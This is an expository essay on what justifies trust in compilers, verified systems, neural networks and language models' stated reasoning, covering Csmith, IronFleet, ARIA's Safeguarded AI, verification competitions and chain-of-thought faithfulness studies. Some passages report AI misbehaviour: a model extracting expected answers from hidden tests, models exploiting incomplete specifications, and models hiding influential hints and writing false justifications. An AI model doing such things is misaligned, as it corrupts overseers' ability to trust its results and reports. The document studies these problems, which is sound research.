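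The method works only if every test program has exactly one correct output. Csmith therefore had to avoid 191 kinds of operation for which the C standard defines no result, including the overflowing addition that Bloch overlooked, and to avoid relying on 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves to the compiler. The vote could still have been wrong if different compilers had made the same mistake, as the program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

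Over three years, researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had formally proved most of its translation steps correct. Six of the bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code were in its front end, which the proof did not cover. Because of one of these bugs, a translated program compared −1 with a value that could only be 0 or 1 and treated −1 as larger.

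Two more faults came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction field, so CompCert could produce an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit. CompCert's proof was valid for the processor as described. CompCert's designers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject such values, and in this case it did.

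Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011 Yang and colleagues had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and the version then in development was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors. In all the others, they found bugs in the middle stage, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it run faster, but they found none there in CompCert. Csmith did not generate programs with strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, among other features, so the result covers only part of the language.

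A few years later, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, running the systems with a tool that dropped, duplicated and reordered network messages, and checking whether bugs found in one system also occurred in the others.

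| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code linking the proved part to the network and disks | 11 | A Verdi server crashes if a request arrives in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allows a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepts any program if the prover has crashed |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

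Most of the 11 bugs in the linking code were serious, and nine made servers crash or hang. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. One lost message could stop a server from ever showing its clients an update, and a repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data.

IronFleet's server discarded repeated requests, but its specification did not require it to. This omission caused no wrong results. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the relevant guarantee differently. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. A customer who read the specification with Fonseca's understanding of the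 guarantee would have expected more than it required.

The build-tool fault is more alarming because the tool would declare any program correct if the prover failed, even a program that asserted something false. The tool read the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and stopped before a second message reporting that the prover had failed. Fonseca and colleagues discovered this because the copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet came with incompatible libraries and could not start.

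Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and found no mistakes in the protocols, though they looked for them. Protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and mature unproved systems have many such mistakes. The proofs therefore seem to have done what their authors claimed, and the faults lay in a few hundred lines of code surrounding the proved parts. This gives proof itself a short track record, covering one compiler and three research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues also caution that they may have missed faults elsewhere because they focused on source code and specifications.

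It helps when developers state what their proof doesn't cover. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs isolated from one another, meets its specification. They listed the parts they had assumed were correct: the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the startup code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware. Two years later the Csmith study made trusting the compiler look risky. Researchers have since compared seL4's compiled instructions directly with its C source for particular processors, so users of those processors don't have to trust the compiler. Some of the other assumptions, such as the one about hardware, are harder to remove. Manufacturers usually describe a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and the ambiguities become apparent when two implementations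 behave differently.

Still, according to Ammann, proved components including seL4 withstood sustained attack by a hired team in a project run by DARPA, the American military research agency. One of the project's systems was a helicopter that carried people.

### Programs that AI systems write with their proofs

Proofs of this kind have taken a great deal of labour. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the British public funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency), estimates that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. The call, part of the programme that Ammann directs, is based on the premise that AI systems can now do much of this work.

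As evidence, ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark for "vericoding", in which a language model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. This is useful even if nobody trusts the model, because a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof regardless of who wrote it.

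David Dalrymple, who founded the programme, also argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that an AI system in training will find a proof checker much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. GPT-5.6 Sol's method of extracting the expected answers from hidden tests would not work on a proof checker. But a system rewarded for accepted proofs can still exploit an incomplete specification. Human programmers asked to sort a list will rarely return an empty one, even if the specification permits it, because they know what sorting is for. Training that rewards only accepted proofs gives a model no particular reason to respect requirements that nobody wrote down. The benchmark's 82% is the rate at which models met the specifications they received, and those specifications could have been incomplete.

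Ammann accepts this, and writes that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. So the programme is also funding tools that search for hidden assumptions and produce awkward examples for a person to judge.

Fonseca and colleagues had already tried one such tool on IronFleet. It disables pieces of a proved program at random and checks whether the program still passes verification. If it does, either the disabled code was unnecessary or the specification omits something that the code provides. When they ran the tool on three relevant functions, it took on average 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts respectively to rediscover the missing requirement about repeated requests. The tool can only reveal missing requirements that the programmer implemented anyway, because otherwise there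 is no code to disable.

ARIA's call also pays for attacks on the finished software. Work runs in eight-week cycles. Teams spend six weeks building and proving a component, a separate "red team" spends a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results. ARIA says the attacks are needed because the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real route of attack, and assumptions may fail once the software is in use.

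### Proving an AI safe against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious kind of proof, about what an AI system would do to the world. In this scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect things outside it, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as modelled. The specification can involve probabilities. For example, it might limit how much more likely some harm becomes if the system acts than if it does nothing.

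An AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid might come with a proof that the chance of a blackout in any year is below one in ten thousand. The proof would rely on a world model that includes power stations, lines, customers and weather. If the model omits the possibility that a heatwave disables several lines at once, the proof is still valid, but the figure may be badly wrong for the real grid.

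Andrew Dickson pressed this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). The threats that worry people most involve biology, human behaviour and large physical systems, and nobody has models of these accurate enough to support strong guarantees. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the present state of the world in enormous detail before the model could predict anything. The doubtful premise in the binary search proof concerned one addition, and Bloch could state the repair in a line, but here most of the argument rests on the doubtful premise that the model and measurements are accurate.

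Supporters of the approach reply that a model can be useful without being exact. Where nobody knows the probabilities, it can include ranges of possible values, and the proof then covers every value in the range. They also propose to keep checking the model once the system is in use. Ammann describes a design where a monitor compares incoming observations with the model, and a simpler backup controller can take over from the main one.

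This is a reasonable answer for the grid, where engineers have good measurements and can fall back on something cautious, although wider ranges make it harder to prove anything useful. The answer is much less convincing for an AI system that designs proteins or advises a government. Such a system might cause harm through a mechanism that nobody modelled, and the harm might be under way before any measurement looked odd. A backup controller also helps only if a safe fallback exists.

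The programme has moved towards easier problems, though it gives other reasons for the change. It originally aimed to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to train specialised AI systems, because general models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. Ammann's plan of May 2026 moves the £18m set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. The plan also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

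ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects will run to completion. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency is now putting £22m into eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

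Cybersecurity needs a much smaller world model. ARIA limits its claim to attacks carried out by sending data to running code, and argues that people can in principle describe every way such code could behave. It excludes attacks that rely on deceiving staff, misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers, or physical signals that leak from the hardware. These exclusions make the proofs feasible, but by the estimate ARIA uses, the attacks it hopes to rule out account for only 30 to 40% of the global cost of cyberattacks.

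## What can be argued about a learned method?

Bloch could trace the fault in binary search to one false premise because somebody had written every line of the routine for a reason. Nobody chose the weights of a trained network, the internal numbers that determine its output. Anyone arguing that the network will work must therefore take their premises from what they know about the subject, the number of rules that training could have produced, or the weights themselves.

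### Generalising from one case

In 1986 Tom Mitchell, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli described explanation-based generalisation, which lets a program learn a general rule from a single example. The program starts with a background theory, a set of general statements about the subject. It uses the theory to prove that the example belongs to the concept it is learning, then keeps only the facts the proof needed.

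In one of their examples, the program learns when one object can safely go on top of another from the case of a red box on an end table. According to the theory, a lighter object can safely go on a heavier one, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 units unless otherwise specified. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, so it weighs 0.1 and the program can prove that the stack is safe. The proof doesn't use the box's colour, so neither does the learned rule, which is that anything whose volume times density is less than 5 can safely go on an end table.

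This rule follows logically from the theory, so it is true if the theory is. One example is enough because the program uses it only to find a consequence worth deriving. But the theory may be false, since a table that weighs 5 units and has a thin glass top might break under a load of 4.

Todd Davies and Stuart Russell (1987) considered cases where background knowledge is too weak to imply the answer in advance. Their premise is a determination, a statement that any two things that agree in one respect also agree in another. If nationality determines native language, then a traveller who meets one Brazilian and hears her speak Portuguese can conclude that all Brazilians speak it. The determination doesn't specify which language Brazilians speak, so the traveller learns that from the single case. The determination then justifies extending the conclusion to other Brazilians, but not to everyone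 else the traveller met that day.

The argument fails where the determination is false. Swiss nationality does not determine a person's language, so meeting a thousand German speakers in Zurich would not show that all Swiss people speak German. Testers often rely on determinations without noticing, for example when they assume that repeated numbers make no difference to a sorting routine.

People train networks to recognise dogs because nobody has a theory from which to derive that a particular grid of pixels shows a dog. Statisticians have an argument about such learned methods that requires no knowledge of dogs.

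### Counting the possible rules

A generalisation bound is a limit on how often a trained rule will be wrong about new cases, calculated from its results on the training cases. The simplest version requires a finite set H of candidate rules, chosen before looking at the data. Training then finds a rule in H that makes no errors on n examples drawn independently from some source.

Suppose a rule in H is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the cases from that source. Its chance of getting all n examples right is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If H contains |H| rules, the chance that even one such bad rule gets a perfect score is at most |H| × e^(−εn). Set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule that training found has an error rate of at most

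(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

If H contains only one rule and δ is 0.01, this comes to 4.6/n, the same as the 99% bound after n clean tests. The extra term, ln|H|, accounts for having chosen the rule by its results. Choosing the best of a hundred candidate systems adds another 4.6 to the numerator, so a developer who reports only the best one needs twice as many clean tests to get the same bound.

The bound on the error rate rises slowly as H grows because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules in H. If specifying a rule takes 1,000 bits, or yes-or-no choices, H contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but ln|H| is only 693. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the error rate is at most (693 + 4.6)/100,000, or about 0.7%.

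For a network whose weights take up a billion bits, ln|H| is about 693 million. With the same 100,000 examples, the upper bound on the error rate is about 693,000%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take about 69 billion examples without an error.

Yet large networks often do well after far fewer examples. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on photographs with random labels. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, although nothing in those labels could carry over to new photographs. The same networks generalise well when trained on true labels, so a bound that depends only on the set of possible rules cannot explain their success.

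Tighter bounds depend on which rule the training found. One approach is to fix a code in advance, as one would for compressing files, and replace ln|H| with 0.693 times the chosen rule's length in bits in that code. If someone can compress the billion-bit network to 20,000 bits, and the compressed version still makes no errors on the training examples, the bound for that version is about 13.9%.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a related approach in 2017, based on how much random noise the weights could tolerate. They obtained error bounds of 16 to 22% for networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups; the networks' error rate on test data was about 3%. By 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues had calculated bounds better than random guessing for compressed language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. These bounds concern how well a model predicts the next piece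 of text, on average, in text like its training data, so they are of very little help to a hospital that wants to know whether the model gives safe medical advice.

Every bound of this kind applies only if future cases come from the same source as the training cases. Even an excellent bound for the network that predicted deaths from pneumonia would have stopped applying once a hospital used the network to decide who needed intensive care. A bound also limits only the average error, so all of the 0.7% could fall on one group of patients.

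If the premise holds, testing the finished network on examples set aside from training is usually an easier way to get a better figure. If it makes no errors on 10,000 such examples, we can be 99% confident that its error rate is below 0.05%, without counting any rules. In practice, generalisation bounds are mainly useful when data are too scarce to set any aside. Their theoretical interest is in explaining why training works at all.

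### Proofs over ranges of inputs

After training, the weights are fixed numbers, and anyone who has them can reason about the calculation they define. A common type of neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Take a network with one input x and two such neurons. The first neuron's total is 2x − 1 and the second's is x. The network's output is the first neuron's output minus the second's. Suppose someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.5 for any x between 0 and 1. Testing cannot cover every number in that range, but an interval can:

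- As x goes from 0 to 1, the first total goes from −1 to 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
- The second neuron's output also lies between 0 and 1.
- The difference therefore lies between −1 and 1.

This is true but too weak, so we split the range in half. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first total is never positive, so the first neuron outputs 0 and the difference lies between −0.5 and 0. For x between 0.5 and 1, the first neuron outputs something between 0 and 1 and the second something between 0.5 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 0.5. The output never exceeds 0.5 in either half, which completes the proof.

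In fact, the output never exceeds 0. The intervals overestimate its maximum because they allow the first neuron to be at its highest while the second is at its lowest, although both depend on the same x. Better tools track each neuron's output as a formula in x. In the upper half, the first neuron outputs exactly 2x − 1, so the difference is x − 1, which is at most 0. The strongest tools combine formulas with splitting, but the work can grow very fast because each neuron that might or might not output 0 can double the number of cases.

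Researchers test such tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 30 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, within which a tool tries to prove that the network meets the specification or to find an input that violates it. The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

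One set of problems concerns 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes for each. In 47 of the problems, the network violated the specification.

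A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for the image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these allowed changes to only one pixel. It solved only 61.5% of 200 problems about two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, even though the people who set the problems had already simplified the networks. Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain operations that are harder to bound.

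Another tool, ACT, came tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. It received full marks on them because nobody produced a counterexample. However, the problem setters had removed images with counterexamples that a standard search could find, and they warn that this set may not expose verifiers that wrongly report proofs.

For image classifiers, the specification is usually that small changes to the pixels leave the label correct. One network in the competition labels 83.5% of a standard set of test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verifier could prove that the label stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Each proof covers only one photograph and small changes to it. Anyone who expects similar percentages for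 new photographs is relying on a track record and on the usual premise that the new photographs resemble the old.

The specification can also poorly match what people care about. In one set of problems, a language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the lists, for example by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The specification requires the right answer for every list in a box that contains known rewordings of a sentence. A proof therefore covers infinitely many lists, but a new rewording may fall outside the box, and nobody has proved anything about the language model.

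Verifiers are programs too and can make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, which had one penalty, were penalised for wrong verdicts or for missing or invalid counterexamples. Most verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a result very close to the limit can depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. For now, people trust these tools largely because of their records. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is an extreme case. Claude Code, an AI coding system, wrote it over two months, and it finished the competition without a penalty.

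### Proofs from an explanation of the network

Range proofs can use a network's weights without any understanding of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation of how a network works would give shorter proofs about its accuracy over all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

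To find the explanation, the researchers examined the trained networks' internal computations, a practice called mechanistic interpretability. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each item in the input a share of influence on the result. In these networks, each number had about 3.4 times as much influence as a number smaller by one, so the largest number dominated. Another part of the network then copied that number to the output.

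Researchers usually test this sort of explanation by removing the parts of the model that it treats as unimportant. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention mechanism that depended on the order of the numbers, average accuracy changed from 99.92% to 99.93%. That is good experimental evidence for the explanation, but not a proof. To get a proof, they assumed that whatever the explanation left out would reduce accuracy as much as possible.

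The simplest proof runs the network on every input. A shorter one uses a fact about how attention mixes numbers. If the network is right on certain related inputs that contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it must also be right on the original input. This reduces the combinations to consider from 64⁴ to roughly 64³. A still shorter proof relies on numbers well below the largest having little influence. It treats them as a group and assumes the worst about which of them is present.

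| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers treated as a group | About 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Some strategies took about as much computation as the last one in the table but proved an accuracy of only 0.0003%. The bounds also depended on the quality of the explanation. Among proofs of the same length that relied on the simple pattern of attention, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that followed the pattern more closely.

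A mistaken explanation cannot make these theorems false. For any network of this design, the calculation gives a number no higher than the network's true accuracy, and a poor explanation makes that number low. This is a great advantage over an informal argument such as "this part of MuZero models the game", which can be persuasive and wrong. This is also why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers found by other means.

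The approach handled small errors poorly. The attention pattern depends on four grids of weights multiplied together, each of which is close to something simple. When Gross and colleagues simplified each grid separately and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, they overestimated the real error by orders of magnitude, which made the bound useless. They could avoid this by multiplying the grids out in full, but that made the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

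That would be a serious obstacle for larger systems. These transformers had a single layer and lacked some standard components, while a modern language model has dozens of layers through which errors could build up. The task was also small enough for the researchers to check every input, so they could have learned everything the proofs established about accuracy by testing.

### Estimates that presume independence

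In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, proposed that people could argue about such systems without assuming the worst. To make what they call a heuristic argument, people treat two quantities as unrelated until they find a reason to think otherwise, and then correct their estimate.

Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range has about a 7.85% chance of being prime. If n being prime were independent of n + 2 being prime, there would be about 6,160 pairs. But nearly all primes are odd, and if n is odd then so is n + 2, which doubles the chance that n + 2 is prime and raises the estimate to about 12,300.

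Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate again, to about 9,240. A prime n above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time, compared with a third of the time for random numbers. The same correction for 5, 7 and all larger primes lowers the estimate to about 8,140. The true count is 8,169.

This is very close, but nothing in the argument guarantees it. The second estimate was further from the truth than the first, even though the reason for the change was sound. Unlike a proof, which stays valid whatever anyone discovers later, a heuristic estimate can move in either direction when someone notices another connection. But it can give an answer where a proof would be impossibly long. For example, we can presume that small errors in a network cancel to the usual extent unless there is a reason to think they don't. Gross and colleagues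 suggest this as one way around their problem with accumulating errors.

The Alignment Research Center has since tried to improve on sampling, or running a network on many random inputs and recording what happens. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small transformers would produce particular words too rare for sampling to catch. One method extrapolated from the typical pattern of the network's internal values, and the other searched for inputs that led to the rare word. Both did better than sampling, but the search did better than the extrapolation.

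The group had a clearer success with a simpler kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks made of plain layers of neurons with random weights. They estimated a particular network's average output over random inputs from a bell curve by working from its weights, without running any inputs through it.

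Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works forward one layer at a time. At each layer it estimates the average output of every neuron and, in more elaborate versions, how pairs or larger groups of neurons vary together. It neglects most finer relationships, but the researchers had to choose carefully which ones to neglect. When they removed two corrections for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

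In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers (those between the input and the output), the best versions of Wu and colleagues' method had about 1,000 times less mean squared error than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, the error was roughly 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed depth and a sufficiently demanding accuracy target, their method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. The proof covers a somewhat different class of neurons from those in the main experiments.

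An alternative to sampling would help most with rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that the average output was the probability of a rare event. With a budget of 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero if the probability is below about one in 5,695. For probabilities a hundred times smaller, their method had a typical error of less than 30% on the same budget.

These results are for untrained networks. The method has no good guarantees once training has given the weights some structure, and Wu and colleagues expect that an improved version would need information about how training selected the weights. The method also requires a formula for the distribution of inputs, which exists for a board game or a simulation but not for the questions people ask a chatbot. The researchers checked the accuracy of their estimates against the results of about 17 billion samples.

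They nevertheless conjecture that reasoning from a network's structure can match or beat any other way of estimating its behaviour, if one knows how training or some other process selected the weights. They admit that this conjecture is bold. If it is true, one could, for example, reason about the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of two chess networks' strategies to estimate how often one beats the other, without having them play.

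### The view that networks can only be tested

Many engineers would say that none of this changes the practical position, and that people can only test a neural network. Joseph Sifakis, who shared the Turing Award for his work on automatic verification, gives some of the reasons for this view in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). He argues that traditional systems are reliable because engineers can prove things about them, whereas AI systems are opaque and empirical, with behaviour that emerges from millions of parameters instead of explicit rules. Safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around one failure per 100 million hours, which he considers impossible to achieve with today's AI components.

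Some properties of networks can be proved, so the claim that networks can only be tested is not literally true. The proofs about the collision-avoidance networks cover whole ranges of inputs that no test could exhaust. Such proofs have also been done for a classifier with 138 million parameters, so they are not limited to tiny networks. The compact proofs established accuracy over every input with far less calculation than testing every input would take.

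However, the sceptics are close to right at present about the language models that people use. The verification tools need a specification written as limits on inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to write "gives sound medical advice" in that form. Generalisation bounds need only a way to mark answers right or wrong, but they start from the results on the training data, so they are a way of interpreting a track record. The heuristic estimates have beaten sampling most clearly on networks that have no practical use.

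Whether the estimates stay right depends partly on what researchers can't explain in a trained network. If this remainder behaves like random noise, presuming independence should work well and the estimates should carry over to real systems. But training selects weights for their effects, and a malicious developer might do the same to hide a flaw. The remainder could then look random and still contain something that matters. The Alignment Research Center's conjecture therefore assumes knowledge of how the weights were selected, which outsiders rarely have.

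Testing alone could not show that a network meets Sifakis's standard either, because 99% confidence would require about 460 million hours of operation without a failure.

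## Does a model's stated reasoning give grounds to trust its answer?

Language models can write out reasons for their answers, which gives a reader something to examine besides test results and weights. Developers train reasoning models to write at length before answering, and the resulting text is called a chain of thought. A reader can use that text either as a proof of the answer or as a report of how the model reached it.

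Suppose someone asks a model whether 8,051 is prime. The model writes that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97, so it isn't prime. Anyone can check this proof with a calculator, and it holds whether the model looked for squares, tried one divisor after another or reproduced a page from its training data. But a reader who wants to accept the model's answer about another number without checking it, on the grounds that looking for squares is a sound way to find factors, needs the text to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. If the model reproduced a page, the proof is still valid but gives no reason to trust the model's next answer.

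In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, which two experts produced using another of the company's models. This seriously limits anyone studying how the model works, but it matters much less to mathematicians who want to know whether the result is true, because they can check the proof.

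Most answers don't come with a complete proof. A model that recommends a drug might cite a trial and explain why its results apply to the patient. A doctor can confirm that the trial exists and that the conclusion follows from it. But it is much harder to confirm that nothing else influenced the recommendation, such as a remark in the question about which drug the doctor prefers. The doctor has to rely on the text as a report of how the model reached its recommendation.

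### Training on steps and training on answers

Developers can reward a model for good reasoning steps or for correct final answers. Ought favoured rewarding steps, on general grounds. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on grade-school word problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also measured trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

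The step-based version of the model learned to imitate solutions that people had written. The answer-based version wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on the ones that reached the right answer. The two versions got about the same share of final answers wrong, but the answer-based version made more errors in its written reasoning. One problem was about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks every two days, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

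Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions to help pick the best one. One kind learned from human labels that marked the first major mistake in a solution. The other learned only from whether the final answer was right, yet its scores agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the labels it trained on (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a bad step is easier to learn than working out the answer.

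| What the model trained on | How the researchers picked its answers | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
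| Its own solutions that a reward model trained on answers scored highest | Reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The trace error rates are rough estimates, because each comes from 200 problems and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. Uesato and colleagues also warned that mathematics is a favourable case for training on answers, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. By contrast, a system rewarded for satisfied users might do well by manipulating them.

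*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. It scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a ten-step solution with each step 95% likely to be correct scored about 0.6. When the reward model scored many solutions to each problem, its highest-scoring solution was right 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

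The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which made the comparison unfair. Lightman and colleagues repeated it on a smaller scale with identical solutions, using the large reward model in place of human labellers, and training on step labels still gave better results. The experiment shows that step labels produce a better judge of solutions, but not that they produce a better reasoner, because the researchers never used the judge to train the model that wrote the solutions.

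Labeling reasoning steps by hand is expensive. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a way to get the labels from the Lean proof checker instead and use them to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language. Formal logic backs these labels, but the verifier itself is learned, so trust in it still rests largely on its track record.

Developers trained the reasoning models that became prominent in 2025 largely through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, regardless of the steps. These models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but their training did not directly reward them for making every step valid.

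*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for bad steps behind right answers to problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning mode, correctly answered that only n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried only one pair of values, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n, though it had written no such examination.

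A grader would give this solution very little credit. Outcome training doesn't seem to have made such shortcuts more common, though. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one from each of three developers, and in each pair the reasoning model took fewer shortcuts. When the researchers presented these steps in a separate conversation, the strongest models classified them as illogical, so a second reading can catch some of them.

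### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

An unfaithful report can consist entirely of true sentences and valid steps, so checking each step may not expose it. Researchers therefore check whether the reasoning mentions something they know influenced the answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added to the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

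In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models learned to do so but mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers instead.

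Young has since run the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so people who see only the answer miss many of them.

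These percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgements are classified. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about what the user believed, two of the methods agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

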